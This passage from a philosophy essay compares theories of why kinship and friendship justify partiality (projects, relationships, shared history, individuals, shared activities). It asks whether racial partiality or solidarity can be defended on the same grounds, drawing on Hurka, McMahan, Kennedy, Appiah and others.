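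When the aim is to rule out racial exclusion, it does not matter whether we call the capacity to relate a property. That capacity protects the girl and her mother because they have it regardless of how the trader relates to them.

The label matters more to theorists who want relations to replace properties altogether. If standing depends on a capacity, Metz disagrees with Singer and with Kantians mainly about *which* capacity. That disagreement is still serious, because a rational being who could never care about anyone would have full standing for a Kantian but not for Metz. Relationships also remain important in Metz's theory, because their value explains why the capacity matters, much as the badness of pain explains why sentience does.

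Neither shared humanity nor the capacity to relate gives a rescuer a reason to prefer one stranger over the other in the race case, or his own child over a stranger's in the kin case. Both children are human, and both can commune and learn. Metz leaves open whether a person who actually shares a communal relationship with us has higher moral status than one who merely could. He should say no, because otherwise the residents of a close-knit white town would gain higher standing than Black families by keeping them out.

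## Why kinship and friendship give reasons for partiality

A mother who saves her own child before a stranger's child needs a reason that the stranger's child does not also give her. Philosophers have looked for this reason in her commitments, the value of the relationship, and the value of the child. Sungwoo Um adds the activities that parent and child share. These accounts differ in how many other ties would also justify partiality, so the choice between them affects the objection that partiality is arbitrary.

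In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes permissions to be partial from duties to be partial. A permission allows someone to give an old friend two units of happiness when she could have given a stranger five, but she does nothing wrong if she helps the stranger. If she neglects a duty of partiality, she wrongs the person she owes it to. Such duties can also demand more than general duties. A mother may have to risk her life to save her child from a river, though she would not have to do so for a stranger. Most people think the parent in the kin case has a duty to save her own child, so an account of that case has to explain why her child could complain if she saved the other child.

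### The parent's commitments

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would justify his choice with a moral principle that permits people to save their wives in such situations. Williams replied that a husband who consults this principle has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would need only the thought that she was his wife.

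Williams also held that people have ground projects, commitments so central to their identity that they provide a reason to go on living. These include attachments to people as well as careers and causes. On the projects view, a mother may save her son because raising him is one of the commitments she has built her life around. This explains why her reason is agent-relative.

Simon Keller objected in *Partiality* (2013) that having a project does not oblige anyone to continue it. A woman who loses interest in the drums after playing for twenty years may sell them, but she may not give up her six-year-old son because she has lost interest in him. Lange describes two replies. Sarah Stroud treats many relationships as joint projects, which may create duties between the people involved. That suits a marriage better than the care of an infant, who has not joined in any project. The other reply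 is that projects explain only permissions, and that the parent's duty comes from something else, such as having made the child dependent on her. This is plausible, but it means her project does not explain why she owes him a rescue.

Keller also thinks the projects view gives the mother the wrong motive. If she dives in because losing her son would destroy a commitment central to her identity, she is thinking about herself. Williams could answer that a mother committed to her son thinks about *him*, and that the commitment stays in the background. But a fact about her would still explain why she ought to save him.

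The view puts almost no limit on which ties count. According to Lange, a project has to involve sustained activity with a goal and pervade a person's life. This excludes passing wishes, but a man devoted to a street gang, or to the supremacy of his race, has a project as much as a mother does. A defender could require that projects be morally acceptable, but she would have to take that requirement from another part of morality.

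### The value of the relationship

Samuel Scheffler argues that the relationship itself gives the reason for partiality. In his view, valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing it as a source of reasons. If someone never thinks that her friend's troubles give her more reason to act than a stranger's, she does not really value the friendship. In Scheffler's view, special responsibilities arise from relationships that people have good reason to value, whether or not they do value them, so a mother who has lost interest in her son still has duties to him.

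Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that personal relationships have final value, meaning they are worth valuing for their own sake. T. M. Scanlon and Diane Jeske defend a simpler version, on which the fact that a boy is a woman's son is itself a reason for her to favor him, and no deeper value explains it.

Keller objects that a mother swimming to save her son thinks of him, not of their relationship. Kolodny can answer that she values the relationship *by* making her son the focus of her concern. The relationship explains why she has more reason to save him than the other child, even if she doesn't think about it. Um's *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality* raises another objection, that it would be absurd to call a parent-child relationship valuable apart from how it makes the parent and child happier. But Scheffler and Kolodny need not say this. They can hold that a good relationship is worth valuing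 for its own sake partly because of what the two people do for each other.

Scheffler's version has a limit, because people do not have good reason to value every relationship they are in. A woman whose husband beats her, for example, has no good reason to value that marriage. But applying the limit requires knowing which relationships people have reason to value, and a racist will say that his tie to other white people is one of them. Scanlon and Jeske have less to say in reply, because they treat certain relationships as reasons without further explanation.

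### How encounters add up

Kolodny tried to supply the missing explanation in two papers published in 2010. He began with what he called the List, all the relationships that give reasons for partiality. It includes kinship and friendship but not merely sharing a race. He then looked for a principle that would explain why some relationships are on the List and others are not.

In *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, Brewer-Davis sets out an account of reasons for partiality that starts from single encounters. In Kolodny's example, many people help a traveller along the road. The traveller has reason to be grateful to each, but once he has repaid them he can move on. If one companion had given him all of that help, he would have a reason for open-ended concern for that companion.

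Kolodny calls the connection between these reasons resonance. A person's reason to respond to a shared history resembles her reasons to respond to the encounters that make it up, but it also reflects the importance of having shared the whole history with one person. Many occasions for gratitude can thus create a reason for loyalty. For Kolodny, this reason is more than the sum of the favours, because otherwise the traveller could return the same number of favours and owe his companion nothing more.

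This theory has limits because a history resonates only with the responses that its encounters call for. Passing a stranger who is getting off a train calls for hardly any response, even if it happens a thousand times. A cruel act gives the victim reason to resent it and demand an apology, and gives the perpetrator reason to make amends. Years of cruelty give them more reasons of that kind, but give the victim no reason to be loyal. Kolodny also excludes groups such as pirates, who come together to harm outsiders. In his view, their shared history gives them reason to make amends and to keep their distance from one another.

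Gratitude cannot explain why a mother should save her baby, who has done her no favours. Kolodny's account of parents starts from the responsibility that society as a whole has for children. A parent meets this responsibility towards one child over many years, and their shared history gives the responsibility a significance for the parent that it does not have for other members of society. What grown children owe their parents depends on how willingly and how well the parents met their responsibilities. Kolodny rejects the shorter argument that parents should favour their own children because they are well placed to do them good. That argument does not explain what siblings owe each other, and it would be a strange thought for a father to have as he rescued his daughter.

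Brewer-Davis objects to starting from a share in a collective responsibility, because a mother might meet her share better by leaving her son with someone else and looking after a needier child. Kolodny relies on shared history to prevent this result, but she thinks he has not explained why shared history matters so much. For example, two friends may meet every week for coffee, though no single meeting seems to call for much of a response.

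Brewer-Davis suggests that encounters matter because people shape each other's beliefs, desires and values, and so help make each other who they are. When much of this influence comes from one person, it makes a life more coherent, just as a story is more coherent when one person writes it than when everybody in a room adds a sentence. This explains why parenthood is so important, since parents usually do more than anyone else to form a child's mind. But a bully also profoundly influences his victim. Brewer-Davis accepts that this gives the victim special reasons, which she says may be reasons for anger or avoidance. Influence alone therefore does not distinguish the relationships that call for favouring someone. She still needs Kolodny's idea that the right response depends on what the encounters were like.

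She improves on Kolodny in her treatment of pirates. A pirate whose shipmate nursed him through scurvy has a reason to nurse the shipmate in return, even though they rob merchant ships together, but he has no reason to help with the next robbery. A bad group can therefore contain real ties, and the favours its members have done one another explain those ties better than their membership does.

Kolodny adds a second principle, which applies even to people who have never met. If someone has a personal history with an institution or a cause, such as a school or the search for a cure for cancer, she has a reason for solidarity with others who share that history. This is the part of his theory most relevant to race, because strangers may have suffered the same discrimination.

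### The value of the child

On Keller's own account, the individuals view, the mother's reason comes from her son's value as a person. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* explains the difference with two burning houses, one containing your parents, Mike and Jean, and the other containing two strangers. You save your parents because they are *your* parents on the projects view, because they are your *parents* on the relationships view, and because they are Mike and Jean on the individuals view.

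Keller supports this with a thought experiment about a pier. A rescuer on the lower level can throw a life preserver, but only someone on the upper level can see who is in the water. The observer calls down increasingly specific information: someone is drowning, it is someone you care about, it is a good friend of yours, it is Donald. Keller thinks the rescuer fully grasps her reason only when she hears that it is Donald. Also hearing that Donald is inhaling water through his nose adds nothing to that reason.

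Um points out that Donald is alone in the water. The example may show how a motive becomes more vivid, but the rescuer doesn't have to choose between Donald and anyone else. If a stranger were drowning beside him, knowing his name would help her choose only if she also knew that he was her friend.

Keller has to explain why a mother should prefer her son to another child who is just as valuable. He answers that the son's value gives her the reason, while their relationship is an enabler, a condition that allows another fact to be a reason but is not itself a reason. He takes this distinction from Jonathan Dancy. If I promise to drive you to the airport, my promise gives me a reason to drive you, and the fact that you did not force me to promise is an enabler. Um replies that we can usually explain an action without mentioning enablers. "I promised" is enough to explain the drive to the airport.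 But if someone asks why the mother saved this child and not the other, she has to say that he is her son, because "he is valuable" does not answer the question. Um concludes that the relationship is part of her reason.

Keller can partly explain why a person's value gives reasons to some people and not to others, because he thinks there are special goods that a person can receive only from particular people. Anyone can keep an old woman company at Christmas, but only her children can give her the good of having her children there. This explains Christmas visits better than rescues, because a lifeguard could save the boy just as well as his mother. Keller could add that a boy would suffer a special harm if he saw his mother swim past him. But most people think she should save him first even if he is unconscious and would never find out.

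The individuals view does not specify which relationships are enablers, and the value of individuals cannot settle this, since everyone has that value. Special goods partly limit which relationships qualify. For example, a drowning man usually gets no special good from being rescued by someone of his own race, though he might if race mattered a great deal to him.

According to Lange, a main worry about Keller's view is that it seems to deny that strangers have any claims on us. *Justifying Partiality* (Lord 2016) defends an alternative to all three views. Lange mentions Lord's work in connection with hybrid and intensifier views, on which projects or relationships modify reasons that come from elsewhere. For example, everyone has a reason to save a drowning boy, and parenthood could make that reason stronger for his mother. The other child would still have a claim on her, which she would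 have to meet if her own son were safe.

### What parents and children do together

Um thinks that what people in close relationships do together, such as having good conversations and giving loving gifts, has intrinsic value, and that the relationship is valuable because it is part of these activities. He thinks that doing these things well is part of a flourishing life. He imagines a boy called Jayden, whose father gives him a toy gorilla for Christmas, and a girl called Alice, who gets an identical toy from an anonymous benefactor. Jayden's toy is special because his father spent time working out what he would like and gave it to him with love.

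Um also describes a "reflexive structure" in close relationships. A husband enjoys making his wife happy, and she is happier because he enjoys it. She would be disappointed to learn that he got nothing out of it. He is not simply using her for his own pleasure, the way a donor might use recipients if he enjoys giving but does not care who gets the money.

This describes marriage and adult friendship well, but a baby does not hope that his father is enjoying himself. For parents of young children, Um has to rely more on his other claim, that the virtues of a good parent require her to take good care of her child. Most people already think that parents should give their children special care, and calling this a virtue does not yet explain why. Um explains it by saying that such care is part of a flourishing life. This accounts better for the mother's interest in being a good parent than for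 her son's complaint if she lets him drown.

Um sets the clearest limit of the four. He applies his theory only to close relationships and doubts that it covers fellow citizens, most of whom do not know one another. Strangers who share a race do not know one another either. But Um leaves open whether wider ties give reasons of some other kind, so his theory does not show that racial partiality is unjustified. Lovett and Riedener (2025), in *Touching the Good*, begin with a case between close relationships and strangers. A neighbour called Lynn has to run a household and a business alone after her partner's car accident. Thousands of people are in Lynn's situation, but most of us would think we have more reason to help her than to help the others. Lovett and Riedener understand special relationships as a form of contact with value, an idea that could apply to neighbours as well as to family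 and close friends.

### An adopted child, an absent father and an unmet sister

Biological kinship and a shared life usually go together, so it helps to look at cases where only one is present. All of these accounts can explain why adoptive parents have reasons for partiality. A couple who adopted a baby girl six years ago have built their lives around her and have a long history with her, and she can receive special goods from them.

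The day of the adoption is harder to explain. The couple have no history with the baby yet, but few people would say they may treat her like any other baby. The projects view can explain this if they have spent years preparing for her. Brewer-Davis admits that mutual influence does not explain why parents should start a relationship with a newborn, but allows that they may have a responsibility from birth on other grounds. Adoptive parents have agreed to look after the child, and this plausibly creates a duty before any history exists.

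Suppose a man leaves before his daughter is born and asks her for money thirty years later. Brewer-Davis thinks that biological parents who took no part in raising a child have no reason to expect partiality from her. Kolodny's theory supports the same answer, because the man neither helped his daughter nor met his responsibilities towards her. But he did owe *her* something when she was a child, because he had helped to bring into the world someone who needed care. This duty came from what he did rather than from genetic closeness. His identical twin would be just as close to her genetically, but nobody thinks the twin would have had a father's duties.

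If the father had instead raised his daughter until she was twelve and then lost touch with her after a quarrel, their history would still give her some reason to help him and some reason to resent him. This is an advantage of Kolodny's account over the projects view, on which she would lose her reason to help him as soon as she stopped caring about him.

The third case concerns two sisters adopted at birth by different families. At forty, one of them learns from a DNA test that the other exists and sees her photograph. Soon afterwards she finds two strangers drowning and recognises one of them as her sister. The sisters share no history or activities, so neither Kolodny's account of encounters nor Um's theory gives her a reason to save her sister first. The projects view gives her a reason only if finding her sister has become important to her. On Brewer-Davis's account, being a sister has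 no special significance in itself, and what two sisters owe each other depends on how close they have been.

Many people would still feel that she should save her sister. One explanation is that they could have a relationship, and each might learn something about herself from the other. David Velleman has argued that people need contact with their biological relatives to understand themselves. If the sister had firmly refused all contact, this reason would be much weaker, although some people might still give it some weight. If shared genes gave a reason by themselves, distant cousins would presumably have some claim too, and a racist who describes his race as a very large family could appeal to the same reason. But the cases of adoption and the twin suggest that genes matter mainly because they usually accompany something else, such as care, responsibility for having created someone, or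 the hope of a relationship.

### Doubts about duties to those near and dear

Arneson's uncertainty about duties to clan members and neighbours might extend to duties between friends. If partialists cannot say why friendship counts and membership of a clan does not, perhaps they are confident about friendship only because they are used to it. Partialists can reply that uncertain cases do not cast doubt on clear ones. People know that a sincere promise binds them even if they cannot decide about one made as a joke. This reply is enough to defend the parent's duty, but it does not settle the disputed cases. Kolodny's theory can help with these because its explanation of the clear cases can also be applied to clans and neighbours.

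Scheffler developed two further objections to special duties, both of which Lange discusses. The voluntarist objection is made on behalf of the person who has the duty. A grown daughter may have to give up a great deal for her parents, though she never chose to be their child. Some partialists try to show that such duties resemble promises, and others accept that people can have duties they never agreed to. The second reply is more convincing, because we have other duties we never agreed to, such as the duty to rescue a stranger when that is easy.

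The distributive objection is that special duties disadvantage people outside the relationship. Lange imagines a society of three people, A, B and C, who have the same general duties to one another. A and B become close and acquire special duties to each other. They already enjoy their relationship, and now B also takes priority over C whenever A cannot help both. Partialists reply that A owes B more than before but owes C no less. A must still rescue C when only C is in danger. But when B and C are both in danger and A can save only one, C will always lose, and in a larger society this disadvantage would fall most heavily on people with few close ties. The objection gives a society reason to make sure that nobody's safety depends on having a friend or relative nearby, but it does not show that the parent should toss a coin.

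### Using these accounts to explain standing

Partialists usually take for granted that a stranger's child has moral standing, and ask why a parent has more reason to save her own. A relational theorist who wants to explain standing itself has fewer options.

The individuals view would bring her back to the properties approach, or very close to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who accepts this view may well conclude that what we owe any being depends on its intrinsic qualities. An intensifier view would not help her either, because it holds that a relationship can only strengthen a reason that already exists. The projects view avoids relying on properties, but it would give a being standing only for people who had made that being part of their projects.

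The relationships view suits her best, especially in Kolodny's version. His theory requires certain capacities, because a traveller cannot owe gratitude to a bridge. But two people can have the same capacities when only one has shared the traveller's journey, so the traveller's reason comes from that shared history, which the capacities only make possible. Um's view is also relational in this sense, although only beings whose lives can go well or badly can flourish through shared activities.

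She can therefore use Kolodny's or Um's account to explain special duties without returning to the properties approach. But neither gives her an account of standing that protects everyone, because both depend on existing ties, and the newborn boy has no ties to the slave trader.

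## Why race differs from kinship, and when racial solidarity is defensible

Kolodny's list of relationships that justify partiality leaves out race, and most people would leave it out too. They agree much less about nations. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan describes a spectrum from family, where nearly everyone accepts partiality, to race, where most people condemn it, and places nationality in between. Nationality is a good test for any proposed difference between kin and race, because compatriots are mostly strangers to one another, as members of a race are, but may also share a history, as relatives do. A proposed difference may rule out patriotism along with racial partiality, or permit both.

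If racial partiality differs from partiality to kin, the difference has to lie in the relations themselves. Racial partiality need not break a rule of equal treatment. McMahan points out that "everyone should be loyal to their own nation" is impartial in form, since it favours no particular person or country, and "everyone may favour their own race" is impartial in the same way. Parents' greater concern for their children cannot explain the difference either, because, as McMahan says, racists could easily defend their preferences if caring more were enough.

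### Knowing one another

A mother knows her son, but the white rescuer in the race case has never met the white stranger. Randall Kennedy, a Black professor at Harvard Law School, makes this point about the Million Man March, which brought at least 500,000 Black men to Washington in 1995. The men called one another brother, but in *My Race Problem and Ours* Kennedy suspects many would have hesitated to lend one of these brothers a hundred dollars or give him a kidney.

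Personal acquaintance explains the race case well, but it would also rule out nearly all national partiality, since a Canadian will never meet most other Canadians. Some people would accept this result. A more awkward case is a small, all-white town where everybody knows everybody else. The residents have helped one another for years and have good reason to continue. If a Black family moves in, joins the volunteer fire brigade and nurses a neighbour through an illness, then after ten years it has the same claim on the town as any other family, and neighbours who deny this were never relying on acquaintance alone.

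Acquaintance also justifies only limited partiality. Davis observes that a person's reason to promote a colleague's interests is confined to their shared working life and lapses when the colleague takes another job, even in the same field. Similarly, the townspeople's years of fighting fires together give them reasons to look after one another, but no reason to favour one another's children in a court case.

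### Hurka on doing good and suffering together

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether national partiality is more like partiality in families or more like racial partiality. He thinks that we can answer only by finding out which relations justify partiality in general, and then how far compatriots stand in them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some things that people do or undergo call for a caring response, especially doing good and suffering evil. Doing evil calls for the opposite.
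2. People who have done good together, or suffered together, have reason to care more about one another than about others who did or suffered the same elsewhere.
3. This reason is stronger the more closely they shared the history, and the more good or evil it involved.
4. Members of a family have benefited one another closely over many years.
5. Most members of a nation have never met, but together they may have done a great deal of good, for example by creating a public health service, or have come through a war.
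6. So some national partiality is justified, but it should be weaker than partiality within a family.

If this is right, white people have no reason to favour one another for being white. A fisherman in Norway and a dentist in Ohio, for example, have never built or endured anything together. When white people have acted together as white people, it has often been to keep others out of schools, jobs or neighbourhoods, and by step 1 that history is a reason for shame and amends. Former SS men who meet to talk about old times also share a history that gives them no reason to be loyal to one another.

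Hurka's account therefore separates race from kinship without treating all strangers alike, which an account based on acquaintance could not do. Its weakness is that many people took no part in the history it relies on. A Canadian born in 1990 did nothing to create the country's public health insurance. She helps maintain it by paying taxes, but so does a foreign worker who pays the same taxes, and on this view he would seem to have as good a claim on her as many citizens do.

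McMahan instead bases national duties on fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme ought to contribute in return, and a nation gives its members a language, institutions and much of what they know. He thinks they owe their gratitude to the nation itself, and help individual compatriots mainly as a way of repaying it. This account would not suit parenthood, because parents owe their care to their daughter herself. The argument also gives white people no duty to their race, because languages and institutions came from particular groups of people, whose membership seldom matched a race.

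### Dependence

A small child depends on her parents for almost everything, but an adult does not depend on strangers of his own race in this way. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that most special duties are really duties to protect people who are especially vulnerable to our actions. This would explain why parents have to feed their own children. But it would not explain why a parent may save her own child first in the kin case, since both children are drowning and each depends completely on the rescuer. A mother may also save her grown son first, even if he stopped needing her years ago.

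A parent can reply that she is responsible for her child's dependence, because she brought him into the world or agreed to look after him. McMahan includes both among the possible sources of parental duty. This reply is plausible, but it makes her responsibility the reason for her duty. The child's dependence then mainly explains what she has to do.

Race can also create dependence. In the segregated American South, many hospitals turned Black patients away or put them in inferior wards, so these patients relied heavily on the few Black doctors. Those doctors had a powerful reason to treat them first because the patients had nowhere else to go, and a white doctor who was willing to treat them had the same reason. Dependence can therefore justify helpers of any race in giving priority to people of one race in certain conditions.

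### What the relationship is worth

In 1991 the philosopher Marilyn Friedman argued that the moral value of partiality depends partly on the value of the relationships it sustains. Personal relationships can be abusive or oppressive, and loyalty may then prolong the abuse or oppression. Her point counts heavily against white loyalty in a segregated town, where white people who hire and promote one another maintain a system of domination.

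A relationship can be good even when people do terrible things for its sake. A slaveholder and her daughter may love each other as much as any mother and daughter. Their relationship gives the mother every reason to pull the girl out of a river, but no right to leave her a family of enslaved people in her will. The value of the relationship cannot explain why the bequest is wrong, because that depends on what the mother owes the people she is giving away.

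Friedman also observed that people have very unequal means of helping those they love. If everyone helps only their own relatives, the results can be disastrous for people whose relatives have little. This makes kin and race harder to separate in practice than in theory. If decades of exclusion have left white families much richer than Black ones, white parents who pay for their children's education and first homes pass on a racial advantage, even if none of them has any racial feeling. They need not apologize for loving their children, but the outcome gives them a reason to support taxes and schools that spread such advantages more widely.

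### False beliefs and bare preference

Racists have usually claimed that members of their own race are cleverer, braver or more honest, not merely that they prefer them. McMahan argues that this leaves racists with a dilemma. They can rely on the visible marks of race, such as skin colour, which do distinguish people but are plainly unimportant. Or they can rely on the virtues these marks are supposed to indicate, but some members of every race lack those virtues and a vast number of outsiders have them. He thinks the falsehood is too obvious to be an honest mistake, and that racists deceive themselves, partly because despising others lets them flatter themselves.

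McMahan raises a similar objection to patriots who appeal to a "national character". Upbringing in one culture may make some traits more common, but it also trains people to admire those traits, so their admiration is poor evidence that the traits are good. People will favour one another on almost any basis. McMahan cites experiments in which participants told that they belonged to a group that overestimated the number of dots flashed on a screen became partial to other "overestimators". He thinks that even a worthwhile shared value does not support a duty to favour those who share it. Perhaps two philosophers who love rational argument may favour each other a little, but if that love gave them a duty to do so, either could escape it by converting to mysticism, and a real duty cannot be escaped that way.

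A racist can avoid the dilemma about virtues by making no claim about them. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls this position intrinsic racism in his essay "Racisms". According to a summary by Oxford University Press, he begins with racialism, the belief that each race has an essence, a set of traits that its members share and others lack. He thinks racialism is false but not in itself immoral. Extrinsic racists add that races differ morally or intellectually, and they discriminate for that reason. Intrinsic racists assign races different moral status whatever their members are like. In a passage quoted on MIT OpenCourseWare, Appiah says an intrinsic racist thinks "the bare fact of being the same race" justifies favouring someone.

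Contrary evidence should persuade an honest extrinsic racist to give up his view, because it rests on factual claims. An intrinsic racist can accept the same evidence and keep his view. If he claims only a reason to prefer his own race, like the racial partisan who disputes Kittay's argument, he can admit that Black people are just as clever and honest, and even that they have equal moral standing.

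Kwame Anthony Appiah found the intrinsic racist's best defence, which compares race with family, unconvincing, according to study questions in Oxford University Press' *Kwame Anthony Appiah*. On this defence, a white man can prefer white people without proving anything about them, just as a mother can prefer her son without proving that he is better than other boys. In *In My Father's House* (1992), Appiah asked why race, without any associated moral characteristics, should be a better basis for distinguishing people than height or hair colour.

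An intrinsic racist could turn this question around and ask why a mother's genes should matter. Kennedy has a good answer, which is that genes don't matter by themselves. He would give the only life jacket on a sinking ship to his own mother rather than someone else's because she looked after him when he was helpless, disciplined him and paid for his education, and because of the qualities he has seen in her. Kennedy criticises American courts that take children from loving foster parents and return them to biological parents who were at fault for the original separation. He regards this "idolatry" of blood as related to racial thinking. On his view, the comparison with family counts against the racist, because strangers of the same race lack what justifies preference within a family.

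Not everyone will go as far as Kennedy. McMahan, for example, includes the genetic connection between parent and child among the possible grounds of parental duty. But even if this connection has some weight, the cases of adoption and of the absent father's twin suggest that it has little, and it must have even less between people whose last common ancestor lived thousands of years ago.

### Kennedy against Howze and Weberman

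Most people condemn racial partiality but make an exception for groups that have suffered discrimination. Many Black Americans, for example, greet Black strangers in the street and feel a duty to "give back" to Black communities. Kennedy rejects the exception. He thinks people should be proud only of what they have achieved, and race is not an achievement. He accepts that Black Americans should be grateful to those who fought for their rights, but he asks why they should be grateful only to Black people. A mob in Illinois murdered Elijah Lovejoy, a white man, in 1837 for campaigning against slavery, and Viola Liuzzo, a white woman from Detroit, died in the struggle for civil rights in the South.

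Kennedy's main example is Stephen Carter, a Black professor at Yale Law School, who held a party for Black students every December and wrote of a deep emotional connection to them. Kennedy doubts that a teacher can keep such feelings out of his official work. The students who come to the party will probably get better letters of recommendation, and the others may feel that they matter less to him. If white professors are neglecting Black students, Kennedy thinks Carter should give those students extra attention. But he should do this for reasons of fairness, which apply equally to white professors and would also support helping Asian American students if they were neglected.

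In *On Racial Kinship*, Howze and Weberman (2001) reply that Kennedy treats race as a matter of skin and hair, when in the United States it is mainly a social situation. They mention three things that make African Americans a real group even if biological races do not exist: other people label them as Black and treat them accordingly, long separation has given them an overlapping cultural background though not a single culture, and they think of themselves as a group. A Black woman who is proud of a Black stranger's success may be thinking that he has overcome obstacles she faces too, and her pride makes good sense even though she chose neither her race nor the obstacles.

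As for the party, Howze and Weberman argue that people should oppose unfair grading and references rather than the affection that might lead to them, just as they oppose cronyism without opposing friendship. This is reasonable in general, but a professor has power over his students' careers, and Kennedy is probably right that a student who isn't invited loses something.

Howze and Weberman deny that white solidarity is defensible on the same grounds. White Americans have no common culture apart from the mainstream one, and being white has mostly meant having privileges that others lacked, so white solidarity has typically served to protect those privileges. But Howze and Weberman do not think a group must have suffered for its solidarity to be defensible. Swedish Americans, for example, may form clubs to enjoy their language, food and history. We can test whether such a club is about heritage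 by asking whether it would welcome a Korean child adopted by Swedish American parents. If it would not, its members care about something other than Swedish culture.

Kennedy proposes a "shoe-on-the-other-foot test" in a part of his essay quoted by the blog A Dissenter's Notes (2019). If people would find a racial sentiment offensive from one speaker, they should presume it is offensive from any speaker. The result depends on how one describes the sentiment. "I care more about people of my race" sounds bad from a white speaker, so by this test it is also suspect from a Black speaker. "I care especially about people who face the same discrimination as I do" sounds acceptable from anyone. The test therefore counts against solidarity based on race itself, but not against the kind that Howze and Weberman mostly defend.

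They also claim only that Black Americans may show one another special concern and that doing so is often admirable, not that anyone has a duty to. Someone who never shows any may deserve criticism, just as someone who never returns favours does. Duties that people already have do not vary with race, so a Black bystander is just as obligated to throw a rope to a drowning white person as to a drowning Black one.

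### Race or a common situation?

People who defend Black solidarity disagree about its basis. The philosopher Tommie Shelby thinks it should rest on Black people's shared oppression and their commitment to ending it, which requires no shared culture or identity. According to Philosophy Talk's *Black Solidarity*, he says solidarity is rooted in justice and differs from a sense of community. Blum, in *Three Kinds of Race-Related Solidarity*, considers solidarity more like community, because both involve a sense of belonging and more concern for fellow members than for human beings as such. According to Scholz, in *Political Solidarity*, Anna Stubblefield models racial solidarity on an ideal family and thinks it justifies partiality as long as nobody else is harmed.

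We can see what defensible racial solidarity depends on by comparing three people who might ask a Black civil rights group in Chicago for help. The first is a white woman who lost her job for supporting the group's campaigns. The second is a doctor who arrived from Nigeria last year and whom landlords turn away because she is Black. Her ancestors were never enslaved in America, and she knows little of the group's history. The third is a Black businessman who has used his money to defeat every measure the group supports and now wants help with a tax dispute. The group has good reason to help both women and very little reason to help the businessman, though only he shares both race and ancestry with most of its members. If the police beat him because he is Black, the group should take up his case, but then he also shares its members' situation.

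The white woman shares the group's purpose and the doctor shares its members' situation, and either seems to be enough. In these cases race mostly helps people guess what others are facing, much as Midgley's zookeeper used an animal's species to judge what it would need. McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing race with deafness. Many deaf Americans are strongly partial to one another, but deafness as such matters no more than being left-handed. They are justified in sticking together because society has excluded them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* adds that people can show solidarity as Black people even if they do not believe in races, because they all live under a system that classifies them as Black.

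Solidarity may not require a common purpose. Zhao (2019), in *Solidarity, Fate-Sharing, and Community*, denies that people who act in solidarity must intend to advance any shared goal. A man who visits imprisoned members of his own persecuted minority, with no hope of changing the law, seems to act in solidarity without such a goal. Hurka's account covers him, since suffering together gives people reason to care about one another whether or not they can address the cause.

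None of this gives a Black rescuer a reason to choose by race when he can save only one of two strangers. Facing the same discrimination is a good reason to march together or to share the name of a fair landlord, but here the danger has nothing to do with discrimination. That could be different on a beach where the white lifeguards ignore Black swimmers. If two people were in trouble there, a Black lifeguard might go to the Black swimmer because somebody else will save the white one. A white lifeguard who had noticed the pattern should make the same choice.

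### A racist with a real shared history

Most white racists share no history with white people in general, but some belong to a group that has suffered and done good together. During the South African War of 1899–1902, the British army burned the farms of Afrikaners (then usually called Boers) and held their families in camps, where about 28,000 died, most of them children. Survivors and their descendants later set up charities and a bank to help poor Afrikaners. From 1948, a government that most Afrikaners supported imposed apartheid.

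Suppose a foreman in Pretoria in 1955 gives a skilled job to a fellow Afrikaner, although a Black applicant is better qualified. He says he has nothing against Black people but that Afrikaners look after their own. His grandmother lost two children in a camp, and an Afrikaner charity paid for his schooling. This history appears to meet Hurka's conditions, and he is not acting on a bare preference for his own race.

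A relational theorist can still criticise the foreman on three relational grounds. First, he draws the boundary of his loyalty in the wrong place. The British also held Black people in camps during the war, and at least 14,000 of them died. Afrikaans is the first language of many people whom the apartheid government classified as Coloured. If suffering in that war or speaking that language is what matters, his loyalty should extend to these people and not to an English-speaking white man whose family arrived in 1950. Second, Afrikaners' common history includes taking land and forcing people to work it, which calls for amends by Hurka's first step. Third, the foreman has ties to Black people whose labour helped to build his city. McMahan's principle of fair play requires him to reciprocate their contribution, and it would be perverse if he owed them less because many had no choice.

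These criticisms are powerful, and some version of them applies to nearly every racist loyalty in history, because people rarely dominate others without having dealings with them. But the criticisms depend on the facts of the case. Suppose that a shipwreck strands forty people, all of whom happen to be white, on an uninhabited island. They survive a famine together, build a village and wrong nobody. Twenty years later, a group of Black refugees radio them from a boat that is sinking offshore. The islanders have plenty of food and could easily reach the boat, but they decide not to help because the refugees are not their own.

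The islanders have drawn their boundary correctly, their history contains no evil, and they have never had anything to do with the refugees. An account that starts from existing ties gives no grounds for condemning them. Levinas or Noddings could reply that the call itself creates a relation. But if anyone who calls has a claim, regardless of who they are or any past dealings, then the islanders owe something to every human being who might need them. They learn of the claim through the call, and switching off the radio would not cancel it. To condemn the islanders, a relational theorist therefore needs a limit on loyalty based on what the islanders owe to outsiders.

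McMahan describes such limits for nations, starting from the limits on families. People are freest to favour their own when they give benefits that they owe to nobody. A father may buy his daughter an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children, but he may not favour her where need or merit should decide. When people prevent harm, partiality can still outweigh numbers to some degree, so a parent may save her own child rather than two others. Partiality counts for much less when people cause harm. A parent may not kill an innocent child for organs, even if there is no other way to save two of her own. McMahan thinks the restrictions on partiality between compatriots are stronger still, because their ties are weaker. The foreman may therefore pay for a young Afrikaner's training out of his own pocket, but he may not give him a job that another applicant deserves.

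Philosophers disagree about where these limits lie, especially in war. Lazar (2013), in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that soldiers' duties to their own community can override some people's right to life but do not permit intentionally killing noncombatants. *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants* disputes Hurka and Frances Kamm's view that soldiers should give more weight to unintended harm to their own civilians than to the enemy's. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, sets part of the limit by restricting which attachments create special duties. He thinks they must have value in themselves and not fundamentally depend on injustice. This would exclude a league for white supremacy but not the islanders, whose attachment to one another does not depend on injustice.

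The islanders' history still matters under a limit of this kind. Appiah's *The Ethics of Identity* distinguishes what social justice requires of people from what they must do as individuals with "thick relations to others", and both apply here. The islanders have to launch their boats. If one of their own falls overboard during the rescue, they may pull her out before a refugee in equal danger, because of the twenty years they have spent together. The same reason would apply to a Black islander who had been through the famine with them.

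## Equal standing with unequal special duties

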